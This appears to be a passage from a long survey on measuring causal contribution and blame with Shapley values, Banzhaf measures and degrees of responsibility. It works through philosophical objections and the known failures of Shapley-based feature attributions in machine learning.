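Car A has the larger share because braking would have been more likely to stop it. The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both cars had taken their best available actions, so it is assigned to neither. If both had braked and crashed anyway, each share would be 0. The method therefore allows for bad luck, which is an advantage over methods that always divide an outcome completely.

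Mu and Najib see no clear consensus on moral responsibility. They do not present this as a theory of it, although they think it could contribute to one. Their model has no separate term for the cost of braking and does not represent what information either car had about the other.

### Blame that belongs only to the group

Applying the efficiency axiom to blame assumes that a group's blame can be divided among its members. In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), Cooper argued that this is only sometimes true. If a stamp collection is old, the stamps in it are old, but a stew can be delicious even though none of its ingredients is delicious by itself. Cooper thought that when a group is responsible, its members may likewise be individually responsible or not.

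His example of the stew kind is a tennis club that has to close. The committee tried hard, and members paid their subscriptions promptly and came to the social events until these failed miserably. The club lacked team spirit, but every member did what anyone could expect of a member. Cooper argues that we judge clubs and members by different standards, so a club can fall below its standard even when every member meets theirs. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would probably reject efficiency in such cases.

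Other philosophers deny that the club's responsibility is the relevant kind. Downie (1969), in *Collective Responsibility*, agreed that some group responsibility cannot be analysed in terms of individuals, but argued that it is not moral responsibility. Narveson (2002), in *Collective Responsibility*, went further and held that only individuals can literally bear responsibility, and that it is rational to assign it in proportion to their contributions. This supports dividing responsibility into shares, but does not by itself single out the Shapley value.

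The tennis club also raises the question of whether the group has any blame to divide. Cooper did not think the club could have avoided closing, except in the uninteresting sense that different people might have kept it open. By Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, a group with no feasible alternative has a blameworthiness of 0, so there would be nothing to divide. Cooper would reject that 0, because he denied that responsibility requires the ability to avoid the outcome. His disagreement with them therefore starts with the value function rather than the efficiency axiom.

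He made the same point about individuals. A driver with poor skills may have been unable to avoid an accident, but we can still hold the driver responsible if most drivers could have avoided it. Likewise, if car B stops badly because its owner let the tyres wear out, it seems wrong for the worn tyres to reduce its share. A defender of the method can calculate the values using the braking ability the car should have had. If that means a failure rate of 0.2, the same as car A's, the two shares become 0.48 each. But someone has to decide what condition a car's tyres should be in before making this correction.

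The fishermen are more like the stamps, since each of them overfished, so using shares is reasonable for them but not for the tennis club. But the formula will divide any number, so whoever applies it must first decide which kind of case they have.

### Rank and duty

A share can also be wrong when everyone agrees that the blame can be divided. Braham and van Hees describe a junior and a senior officer who are both present when soldiers receive an order. If the officers' orders conflict, the soldiers must obey the senior officer, and everyone assumes they will. The junior officer orders the soldiers to execute a prisoner of war, which is a crime, and the senior officer says nothing. The order and the silence are both necessary for the execution, so each officer has a causal share of 1/2. Braham and van Hees think the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he had the authority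 to prevent the execution.

Friedenberg and Halpern's method does not automatically correct this. If either officer could have prevented the execution at no cost, each again gets a share of 1/2. If the analyst assumes that refraining from the order would have cost the junior officer 40, with N = 100, the shares become 0.7 for the senior officer and 0.3 for the junior. But nothing in the story indicates that refraining would have cost him anything, so the analyst would be choosing the figure of 40 to reflect a judgement about rank.

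Braham and van Hees list other factors that a causal share leaves out, including who took the initiative, who gained and how voluntary the actions were. They conclude that causal shares can show differences in people's responsibility only when their actions are equally culpable, or when responsibility means causal contribution.

The combined view does better with a variant of Braham and van Hees's five-member committee, in which the members with 35 and 20 votes can pass a proposal together. A third member, with 15 votes, joins them in supporting a proposal that will foreseeably harm someone. The proposal would have passed anyway, so the third member made no causal contribution. Braham and van Hees suggest that this member may still be blameworthy, because only luck made the 15 votes unnecessary. A measure based on beliefs can assign the member a positive degree of blame if the member thought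 beforehand that those votes might matter.

Accounting for agents' beliefs and costs does not settle who is to blame when duties matter. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident by acting differently. The other obeyed the rules but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A measure that considers only consequences gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the rules. Triantafyllou and colleagues use such measures because they give clear practical guidance, and regard them as a complement to judging people by their duties. Friedenberg and Halpern leave departures from legal norms to future work.

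### When doing better brings more blame

One reason to assign blame is to encourage people and machines to behave better. Mu and Najib, for example, study agents that subtract a penalty for responsibility from their reward. Such a penalty can discourage agents from performing better if doing so increases their share of the blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this can happen with the Shapley value. They measure a team's failure by how far its result falls short of the best possible one, and a coalition's value by how much of that shortfall it could have recovered if the others had behaved as they did. If the result is the probability of avoiding the crash, this again gives 0.64 and 0.24 for the two cars, so the problem is not limited to an unusual version of the method.

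In the counterexample, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and it earns 0.9 otherwise.

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team loses 2, and either agent could have recovered all of it by choosing 2, so each has a blame of 1. If one of them chooses 1 instead, the team earns 0.9 whatever the other agent does, and the loss falls to 1.1. The other agent is now a null player with no blame, and the one that improved has all 1.1, so doing better has raised its blame from 1 to 1.1.

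Triantafyllou and colleagues use the example to prove that no method, including the Shapley formula, can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom while also guaranteeing that an agent's blame never rises when it improves the team's result and the others behave as before. The 1.1 can be defended as a description, because only that agent could have recovered the remaining loss, but it is hard to defend as a penalty, because it gives the agent a reason to return to the worse choice.

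The Banzhaf measure does not solve this problem. With two agents it equals the Shapley value, so it gives the same 1 and 1.1. With more agents it can also assign more blame than there is loss. For example, if someone used the measures of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 to divide the blame for one discount, the shares would add up to 5/4. In a simulation with four agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues found this over-blaming when at least two agents had to change their behaviour to fix the result.

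They propose an alternative called average participation. For each nonempty coalition, it takes the loss that the coalition could have recovered and divides it equally among the members who make a difference to at least one coalition. It then averages these shares over all nonempty coalitions. In the counterexample, the improving agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73, but the method leaves about 0.37 of the remaining loss of 1.1 unassigned. It also guarantees only a weaker form of the incentive property, which covers cases where the same agents make a difference before and after the change.

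Incomplete records make the choice harder. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated the agents' behaviour and applied the Shapley value to the estimate. This typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A cautious version never gives an agent more blame than it would get if its behaviour were fully known, but it assigns less blame in total, which weakens the incentive to behave well.

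### What the formula decides

Most of the moral judgement in these examples enters through the value function. Friedenberg and Halpern say that their measure of group blame is separable from their use of the Shapley value, so someone who prefers another account of group blame can still use the Shapley value to divide it. The choice of account makes a large difference. In the committee example, multiplying N by ten would roughly double member 1's degree of blame, from 0.073 to 0.148, because the cost of changing her vote would excuse her less.

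Assumptions about the people outside a coalition matter as much, and they can change the shares even when the cars' actual behaviour stays the same. Suppose cars outside the coalition brake half the time instead of doing their best to prevent the crash. The coalition values then become 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.48, and the shares fall from 0.64 and 0.24 to 0.36 and 0.16. If outsiders did their best to cause the crash, every coalition would have a value of 1 and neither car would have any responsibility.

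Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, make a similar choice explicit. They use the Shapley value to divide responsibility for a failed run of a computer system among the system's states. If a state is outside the coalition and the run never reached it, the analyst can assume that it works either towards a correct result (the optimistic assumption) or against one (the pessimistic assumption). Only states on the failed run can have any responsibility under the optimistic assumption, but the pessimistic assumption removes that limit.

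The formula also builds in moral assumptions. Symmetry gives the two officers equal shares unless the value function distinguishes them. Efficiency makes each person's blame depend on how many others share it. If two hundred identical fishermen had emptied the lake and the group's blameworthiness were still 1, each would have a degree of 1/200 instead of 1/100, even though each had overfished just as much and with the same expectations. Someone who thinks a fisherman's blame should not halve because twice as many people overfished has to reject efficiency, whatever value function the analyst chooses.

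## The view that no single number can do the work

For a single discount, the operator now has a Shapley value of 1/6, a normalised Banzhaf share of 1/5, a Banzhaf measure of 1/4, a power to prevent of 1/3 and a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Each number is correct by its own definition. Baron and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the right one if the aim is to find out how much the operator caused the discount. In their view, causation by itself has no degrees, and people use the phrase "degree of causation" for several different quantities.

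Their scepticism applies only to particular events. They find it plausible that one kind of factor can be a stronger cause than another across a population, as when doctors compare smoking and obesity as causes of heart disease. Their scepticism therefore does little to weaken the view that a credit share measures power over a type of outcome. It challenges the view that a share measures how much someone contributed to one event, and the hope of deriving responsibility from that contribution.

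### Beans and cilantro

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio reaches a similar conclusion in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*. She argues that one cause can come closer to being sufficient for an effect while another comes closer to being necessary. Her example is a dish made with black beans and cilantro, in which any beans would do but no other herb could replace the cilantro. The beans contribute more by the sufficiency criterion because they are a larger part of the dish, while the cilantro contributes more by the necessity criterion because it is irreplaceable. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between the criteria, so she concludes that it makes no sense to ask which ingredient was more of a cause.

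The same conflict arises in the discount example if permissions are common and requests are rare. Suppose the default permits the discount with probability 0.99, and the operator and the user each ask for it with probability 0.05, all independently. The developer's permission is necessary, but it leads to a discount less than 10 percent of the time (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). The operator's request is not necessary, but it succeeds 99 percent of the time. The developer therefore ranks above the operator on necessity but below the operator on sufficiency.

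Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that a conflict between criteria does not make something an illusion. Utilitarians and Kantians sometimes disagree about whether an action is right, but hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. Theories of causation also conflict. When two events were each sufficient for an effect, a simple counterfactual theory counts neither as a cause, while an energy-transfer theory can count both.

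This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about an action cannot both be right. The statements that the developer's permission was necessary and that the operator's request was almost sufficient are both true. They conflict only if each is supposed to measure some further quantity, and Sartorio doubts that this quantity exists.

Demirtas also argues that we would lose too much by giving up degrees of causation. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, and governments need to know whether bad roads or bad driving is the main cause of accidents before they spend money on either. He thinks degrees of causation explain all such questions with one principle, while any replacement would probably need several. However, he defends the existence of degrees, not a method of measuring them, so his argument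 could succeed without helping anyone choose between 1/6 and 1/4.

### Contributing to a causing

Alex Kaiserman (2016) takes a position between these two in *Cause and Context*, comparing causing something to surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together, and it would be odd to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributed more to the surrounding. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm may together cause a crash. Neither caused it "a lot", but one may have contributed more to the causing.

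Kaiserman measures this by how close each cause came to being sufficient by itself. For causes C₁, …, Cₙ that together caused E,

contribution of Cᵢ = P(E | Cᵢ) / Σ P(E | Cⱼ)

where the sum runs over all n causes. In his example, the chair of a committee has two votes and three other members have one each. They all vote against replacing old equipment, which later injures an employee. Three votes are enough to pass the motion, so Kaiserman counts four causings of the injury: the chair together with each of the other members in turn, and the three other members together.

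If each member has a 0.5 probability of supporting the motion, it passes with probability 0.875 if the chair supports it and 0.625 if a particular ordinary member does. In a causing made up of the chair and one ordinary member, the chair contributes 0.875/(0.875 + 0.625), or about 0.58, and the ordinary member about 0.42. In the causing made up of the three ordinary members, each contributes 1/3. An ordinary member thus has two degrees of contribution to the same injury, and the formula does not combine them.

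The discount has two causings of this kind, one by the developer and the operator and one by the developer and the user. If the permission and each request are as likely as not, the discount goes through with probability 3/4 given the permission and 1/2 given either request. The developer contributes 3/5 to each causing, and the operator contributes 2/5 to the one it shares with the developer.

In a 2018 survey that Baron and colleagues quote, Kaiserman wrote that "more of a cause" can refer to various quantities, none better than the others except for a particular use, so he does not claim that this 2/5 makes the other numbers wrong. Baron and colleagues ask why all these quantities should count as degrees of causation. If causation is one relation, most of them must be degrees of something else. If each belongs to its own kind of causation, there must be far more kinds than the two that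 some philosophers accept. The dispute is partly about a word, and both sides would want an analyst to state which quantity a number measures.

### Responsibility without degrees of causation

One argument for treating the quantity as causation appeals to practice. Courts and ordinary people hold some contributors more responsible than others, and this is reasonable. It would be reasonable only if some people caused the outcome more than others did, so causation comes in degrees.

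Baron and colleagues accept the practice but deny that it depends on degrees of causation. They use an example from Sartorio in which several people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid reaches the water, but only a drop of Z's does because the rest evaporates. X seems more culpable than Z. The fact that X caused more pollution is enough to explain this, so X need not also be more of a cause of the pollution.

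Dividing liability by the amount of harm each person caused doesn't always give the right result. Suppose a company goes bankrupt after one director loses a million dollars through mild negligence of a kind common among directors, and another loses a hundred thousand through egregious negligence. If the second director seems more liable, that is because negligence also comes in degrees. When several attackers kill someone, the death can't be divided into parts, but one attacker may have struck harder or done more of the planning.

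Necessity can also explain differences in culpability. In another of their examples, three bullies torment a child. Y joins in only if X goads him, and Z joins in only if X or Y does. Without X there would be no bullying, but X and Y would carry on without Z. Someone who believes in degrees of causation could say that X is more culpable because he was more of a cause, and more of a cause because he was more necessary. Baron and colleagues drop the middle step and say that X is more culpable because he was more necessary. They call this "cutting out the middleman", and it works whenever the degree of causation depends on some other graded feature.

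By itself, the strategy proves only that we can do without degrees of causation, and its proponents need a further argument to show that we should. As they acknowledge, a similar move would replace causation itself with counterfactual dependence, if causation consists in such dependence.

### Ideas, hours and words

They use the writing of their own paper as an example. Suppose author A had the guiding idea but did almost no other work. B put in the most hours, on references and other tasks that someone else could have done. C wrote most of the words. A leads on necessity, B on time and C on text. All three matter to them. They may owe A the most gratitude and still expect A to do the revisions because A did so little else. If someone asks who contributed more, they can only ask "more what?", and the answer "more causing" would not help.

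Could these measures be combined into an overall degree, as people combine blood pressure, cholesterol and lung function into a judgement of overall health? Baron and colleagues argue that they could not:

1. Degrees of causation must put the causes of an outcome in a single overall ranking, because their job is to determine who is more responsible.
2. That ranking would have to combine several underlying ones, such as rankings by necessity and by sufficiency.
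3. No method of combining rankings meets all the conditions that such a method should meet.
4. So there is no single overall ranking, and nothing can do the job of degrees of causation.

The third premise comes from a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. Applied to causes, the first condition is that the method must work for every possible pattern of underlying rankings. Second, a cause that is ahead of another on every measure must be ahead overall. Third, the overall order of two causes must not depend on how either compares with any other cause. Fourth, no single measure may always determine the result.

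Some invented figures show how the problem arises.

| Author | Ideas | Hours | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 70% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 25% | 80% |

Suppose one author ranks above another if they are ahead on at least two of the three measures. A is ahead of B on ideas and words, B is ahead of C on ideas and hours, and C is ahead of A on hours and words. Each author ranks above one colleague and below the other, so nobody comes first.

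But Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the causes on each measure, and the table also gives percentages. Averaging them ranks all three causes, with C at 37 percent, A at 33 percent and B at 30 percent. A weighted average meets all four conditions as Baron and colleagues word them, because their third condition lets the overall order of two causes depend on their values on each measure. So the theorem does not rule out an overall degree when the measures are numbers on scales that can be traded off against one another.

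The difficulty is choosing the weights. If all three measures count equally, C comes first. If ideas count for half and the other two for a quarter each, A comes first with 45 percent. If hours count for half instead, B comes first with 40 percent. Nothing in the history of the paper determines which weights are correct, and the authors could reasonably use different ones when deciding how much gratitude each is owed and when dividing up the revisions. This example therefore gives the sceptics better support than the theorem does.

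The first premise is also doubtful. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue in *Degrees of Token Causality* that degrees of causality can be useful without being unique. A map of the causes of obesity made for the British government has 108 factors, and nobody can act on a list that long without knowing which factors matter most. Someone with diabetes who wants to prevent another episode of low blood glucose can ask what made the last one more likely, what brought it on sooner and what made it worse, and can act on any of the answers. Nutrition scientists agree that poor diets cause chronic disease even though they use different scores for diet.

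Illari and colleagues also reject the idea that people who give graded answers in experiments are only reporting how confident they are. In one experiment about businesses that dumped waste, some participants were completely confident that one business was a weak cause. This is good evidence that people think of causation in degrees, but not that they have a single scale in mind.

They agree with the sceptics, however, that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. This leaves the first premise unrefuted only for moral responsibility, the use that Baron and colleagues care about most, and even there it has a problem. Moral responsibility also has several dimensions, since it depends on what the person knew and intended, and on what they would have had to give up to act differently. Baron and colleagues answer that people do not usually combine legal, moral and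 other kinds of responsibility into one. But we can also ask whether the dimensions of moral responsibility combine into one overall ranking. If they do not, it is no objection to degrees of causation that they fail to provide such a ranking.

### Responsibility in proportion to contribution

Sara Bernstein uses the name Proportionality for the principle that, other things being equal, a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much their actions caused it. Anyone who wants to turn a share of causal contribution into a share of responsibility needs something like this principle.

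Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, poses a puzzle about two assassins who, unaware of each other, shoot the same person at the same time. An ordinary victim would die from one bullet, while a hardy victim dies only because both bullets hit. Is each assassin more responsible for the death of the ordinary victim, since each shot was sufficient, or for the death of the hardy one, since each shot was necessary? Bernstein concludes that it is indeterminate which causal relation moral judgements rely on.

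Each assassin's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, just as the values for the committee of three were the same under either voting rule. Each assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2 when the victim is ordinary and 1 when the victim is hardy, so it follows the necessity criterion.

In *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) ask what conditions a measure of causation must meet to serve as a basis for responsibility, and propose two. They defend Proportionality by choosing the sufficiency criterion.

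First, a measure must not automatically give all necessary causes the same value. If ten units of a chemical are needed to wipe out a species of fish, and one company dumps nine and another dumps one, both contributions were necessary, but the first company seems more responsible. Second, adding independent causes must not reduce the contribution of those already present. If two companies each dump ten units, a third company that does the same should not make the first two less responsible. Kaiserman calls the opposite assumption, that responsibility is a fixed amount to be shared out, the "pie fallacy".

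The Shapley value fails both conditions when the companies are the players. Two players who are both necessary are always interchangeable, so the companies that dumped nine units and one unit get 1/2 each. Treating each unit of chemical as a player would give them 9/10 and 1/10, but it would not help with the second condition, because adding the third company still lowers the other two companies' shares from 1/2 each to 1/3 each.

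A simple measure of sufficiency is the probability of the outcome given the contribution. With even chances, the operator's request leads to the discount with probability 1/2. This does not change if a reseller can also ask, whereas the operator's Shapley value falls from 1/6 to 1/12. But the discount goes through with probability 3/8 overall, so even an uninvolved bystander would score 3/8. The measure can therefore compare causes only after some other test has identified them.

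People who agree with Chockler and Halpern that a wider margin makes each voter less responsible will reject the second condition. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest attributing the lower responsibility in such cases to normality. When a thousand companies pollute, polluting can look like accepted behaviour, which may partly excuse each of them. This explanation fits polluters better than voters, because voters have done nothing that needs an excuse.

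Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs hold that each assassin contributed more to the death when the victim was ordinary than when the victim was hardy. They argue that the moral comparison remains hard because each killer of the hardy victim could have prevented the death by not shooting, and failing to use that ability deserves extra blame. Other things are therefore not equal, so Proportionality does not apply.

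This saves the principle by narrowing its scope. In the discount example, the developer could have prevented the outcome without anyone else's help, and the operator could not. If that difference matters morally, Proportionality cannot be used to compare the developer with the operator. It can still be used to compare the operator with the user, but their shares are equal under every measure discussed so far.

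Other philosophers reject Proportionality altogether. Demirtas discusses ten teenagers who push a boulder off a trapped climber. One is stronger than the rest, but all ten are necessary and all push as hard as they can. Even if the strongest contributed more, it doesn't follow that she deserves more praise, because someone can accept degrees of causation and deny that responsibility is proportionate to them. *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* (Talbert 2024) uses cases from Sartorio and Bernstein to argue that blameworthiness does not depend on such causal relations. If Talbert is right, no measure of causal contribution can be a measure of blameworthiness.

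### Naming a share for what it counts

These objections do not make the arithmetic of credit shares wrong. If the sceptics are right, each share still measures something, but it should not be called "the operator's causal contribution".

| Operator's number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1/6 (Shapley value) | The fraction of joining orders in which the operator completes a winning coalition |
| 1/5 (normalised Banzhaf) | The operator's part of all the times that any party is critical in a sufficient set |
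| 1/4 (Banzhaf measure) | The fraction of the other parties' possible choices that leave the outcome up to the operator |
| 1/3 (power to prevent) | The fraction of winning coalitions that would fail without the operator |
| 2/5 (Kaiserman's measure) | How close the operator came to being sufficient, relative to the developer |
| 1/2 (degree of responsibility) | How few changes would make the operator critical |

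These descriptions make clear that the six numbers measure different things, so someone who needs a number can choose the one that fits their question. They also make it easier to judge whether a number is a good reason for treating one party differently from another. X caused more of the pollution than Z, which is a good reason to charge X more for the clean-up. The discount needed the developer's permission but not the operator's request, and that is a good reason to ask the developer for a stricter default. The developer also completes a winning coalition in four of six imaginary orders and the operator in one, but it is much less clear why the developer should therefore bear four times as much blame.

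## Does a share predict what changes if someone acts differently?

A seller who wants to stop the forbidden discounts needs to know what would have happened if one of the parties had acted differently. The Shapley values don't show this in the discount example, because no party's share equals the amount by which the outcome would fall without that party.

| Who holds back | Combined Shapley value | Fall in the outcome |
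|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1/6 | 0 |
| User | 1/6 | 0 |
| Developer | 2/3 | 1 |
| Operator and user | 1/3 | 1 |

The operator's 1/6 share comes entirely from the case in which only the developer has contributed so far. The seller is interested in the case in which both the developer and the user have contributed. That case has a weight of 1/3 in the formula but adds nothing to the operator's share.

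The shares don't determine the effects either. Another agent might grant the discount if the developer's default requires it, or if the operator and the user both ask. The developer again completes the winning coalition in four of the six orderings, and the operator and the user in one each, so the Shapley values are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf measures are also unchanged. But when all three parties contribute, the developer's withdrawal would not prevent the discount, as it would with the first agent, because the two requests are enough.

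Shares predict effects when contributions simply add up. If three people put money in a box, each person's marginal contribution is the same whatever order they contribute in, so each Shapley value equals the amount that would be missing without that person. The prediction can fail when the effect of one contribution depends on the others.

### Parfit's rescue missions

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued against a simpler version of this mistake, the "share-of-the-total" view that people who produce a benefit together each produce a share of it. In one of his cases, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and five people stand on a platform to raise the lift, though the weight of four is enough. An equal share is twenty lives each, but if any one of the five had stayed away, all hundred miners would still have lived.

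The mistake matters more when a rescuer could save other people instead. Suppose you could either join three others on the platform to save a hundred people or go elsewhere and save ten alone, and a fifth rescuer will take your place if you go. Going elsewhere raises the total number saved from 100 to 110. Yet joining looks better if you compare your equal share of the credit, 25 lives, with the ten you would save alone.

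Equal shares can also understate the difference you make. Suppose all four rescuers are needed to save a hundred miners, nobody can take your place, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so on this view you should leave, even though the hundred miners would then die.

Parfit instead asks what difference an act makes. This seems to excuse people who cause a harm that others would have caused anyway, such as two gunmen who shoot the same victim at the same moment. He answered that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The operator's and user's requests form such a set. Someone can therefore criticise both parties without claiming that either request alone changed the outcome.

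### Sempere's defence of shares

In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere defended shares against measuring people's impact by what would have happened without them. He was writing for people who want their donations to do as much good as possible and who often measure their own impact that way.

In his main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each can claim an impact of 15 because P needs both donations. Their claims add up to 30, although the total is 15. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each can claim only 10, but the total is 20. Donors who choose the larger personal claim may therefore end up with the worse result. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the first case and 10 each in the second, so choosing the larger Shapley value favours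 the better plan.

Individual counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total value produced. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Sempere describes a similar case in hiring, where an organisation has one position and several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. With two applicants, this has the same structure as the discount game, so the Shapley value gives the organisation 2/3 of the value and each applicant 1/6, though neither applicant makes any difference if the other is available.

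The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the Shapley value looks good in such examples when people are deciding together, but not when others have already committed. If Bob has already given his $1,000 to P, Alice can complete P and create 15 units, or fund Q and create 10. Her Shapley value for completing P is 7.5, so if she simply compares shares, she will fund Q and create 5 fewer units. Ord suggested treating commitments like Bob's as part of the environment and applying the Shapley value only to decisions that are still open.

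The double counting in Sempere's example is therefore less of a fault than it looks. Alice and Bob are both right that P would have failed without them. Their two claims of 15 mislead only if someone adds them up or compares them with claims about a different plan. The donors lack a way to coordinate, and once each expects the other to give to P, giving to P is the best either can do alone.

Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, answered both Ord and Parfit. He treats all five rescuers as players in the mission where someone could replace you. A group of four is worth 100 lives, and a smaller group that includes you is worth 10. All five together are worth 110 if you go elsewhere and 100 if you join the others. Your Shapley value is 28 if you go elsewhere and 26 if you join, so going elsewhere is better, as Parfit said. In the mission where nobody can replace you, the same method gives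 you 62.5 if you join and 50 if you leave, so joining is correctly ranked higher.

These answers rank the options correctly, but the ranking comes from the totals of 110 and 100, which the analyst already had to know and could compare directly. If the full group's value rises and every other group's value stays the same, each of the five shares rises by a fifth of the increase. Going elsewhere saves ten more people but adds only 2 to your share, the same amount it adds to each of the other four.

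Another problem is that Sempere's shares for the crowded platform depend on who came first, although in 2019 he praised the Shapley value for giving the same result regardless of order. If all five rescuers notice the emergency at once, he gives each a fifth of the lives saved. If four are already there when the fifth joins in, he gives the four a quarter each and the latecomer nothing. The second result matches the difference the latecomer makes, but to get it he has to count the other four as already committed, which is Ord's proposal.

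Sempere has a reason to resist that proposal as a general rule. If Alice always treats Bob's commitments as fixed, Bob can steer her money to his favourite charity by donating first. This is a good reason to be careful about rewarding early commitments, but it doesn't change what Alice's money will do once Bob has donated. Sempere separates five uses of such numbers (to coordinate, award, punish, incentivise and attribute) and warns against confusing them. Predicting what happens if one party acts differently is another use, and his examples don't support it.

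### Shares for a model's inputs

The most detailed evidence comes from machine learning. There, the players are a model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and age, and the shares divide the model's output among them. People often use these shares to predict what would happen if an input changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

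*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) showed that a share can mislead someone about the effect of changing an input, even when the model has only one. If the model's output is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population, the average output is 0. For a person with x = 1 the output is 2, so the input's share is 2. That output is already the highest possible, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1, yet the large positive share might lead a person who wants a higher score to raise x.

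Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and each average 0. The expected output is 0 until every input is known, so the formula divides the output equally, whatever the inputs' values. If the inputs are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each share is 5. Raising the first input by one raises the output to 20, while raising the second by one raises it only to 11.

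An analyst also has to decide what v(S) means when some inputs are missing, a choice Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22. One option is to average over the values the missing inputs tend to have, given the known ones. This can give a share to an input the model ignores. For instance, if a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, ethnicity can still have a share because it helps to predict the postcode. That share may help an auditor looking for indirect discrimination, but editing the ethnicity field would not change any decision.

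The other option is to fill in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones. An input the model doesn't use then has a share of 0. However, the calculation includes combinations of inputs that never occur, and the model's behaviour on them may be arbitrary. Other researchers exploited this to build models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial combinations, so the shares made them look fair.

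### An irrelevant input with the largest share

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared shares with a logical test of relevance. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. This is close to the strong NESS test. They searched small yes-or-no classifiers and found cases in which irrelevant inputs had larger shares than relevant ones.

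One of their classifiers works like an alarm with three sensors and a power switch. It sounds if the switch is on and exactly two sensors are active. Right now the switch is on and all three sensors are active, so it is silent. Turning off any one sensor would make it sound, while turning off the switch would change nothing. The switch is also irrelevant by the logical standard, because three active sensors guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off.

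To calculate the shares, let v(S) be the probability that the alarm sounds when the inputs in S have their actual values and each of the others is set to on or off by a fair coin toss.

| Active sensors in S | v(S) without the switch | v(S) with the switch | Added by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley formula gives each row a weight of 1/4, so the switch has a share of 11/64, or about 0.17. The shares must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each sensor. The switch is the only input that makes no difference, yet it has the largest share in absolute terms. Its share comes entirely from cases in which at least one sensor's state is unknown.

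In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such classifiers exist for any number of inputs from four upwards. The title is broader than the proof, because a different value function removes this fault. Suppose v(S) is 1 if the values of the inputs in S guarantee that the alarm stays silent, and 0 otherwise. The switch is then a null player with a share of 0, and each sensor has a share of 1/3. But that 1/3 still doesn't predict the effect of a change, since turning off any one sensor sets off the alarm.

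### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result, which applies to every method that is complete and linear. Completeness, the counterpart of efficiency, means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference cases, called the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem therefore covers SHAP, the best-known tool based on the Shapley value, and Integrated Gradients, which works differently.

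Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one input changes slightly. The user sees only that input's share and has to decide between the two. Let a be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models whose output rises, and b the lowest among all those whose output falls. The theorem says that

a + b ≤ 1

A user who ignores the share and tosses a coin already reaches the limit, with a = b = 1/2. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours the user might want to tell apart, such as the model responding to the input and not responding to it at all.

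The proof shows that an input can have any share, however the model behaves near the user's case. Completeness ties the shares to the average output on the baseline, so changing the model's outputs for cases far from the user's can give the input any share without changing the model's behaviour nearby. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the input's share of 2 means that the output is above average, but it doesn't indicate the slope at that point.

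The theorem requires the baseline to include cases outside the small range of changes that the user cares about. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and shares work well for them. The theorem concerns the worst case, so knowing how developers trained a model might still help a user do better than guessing.

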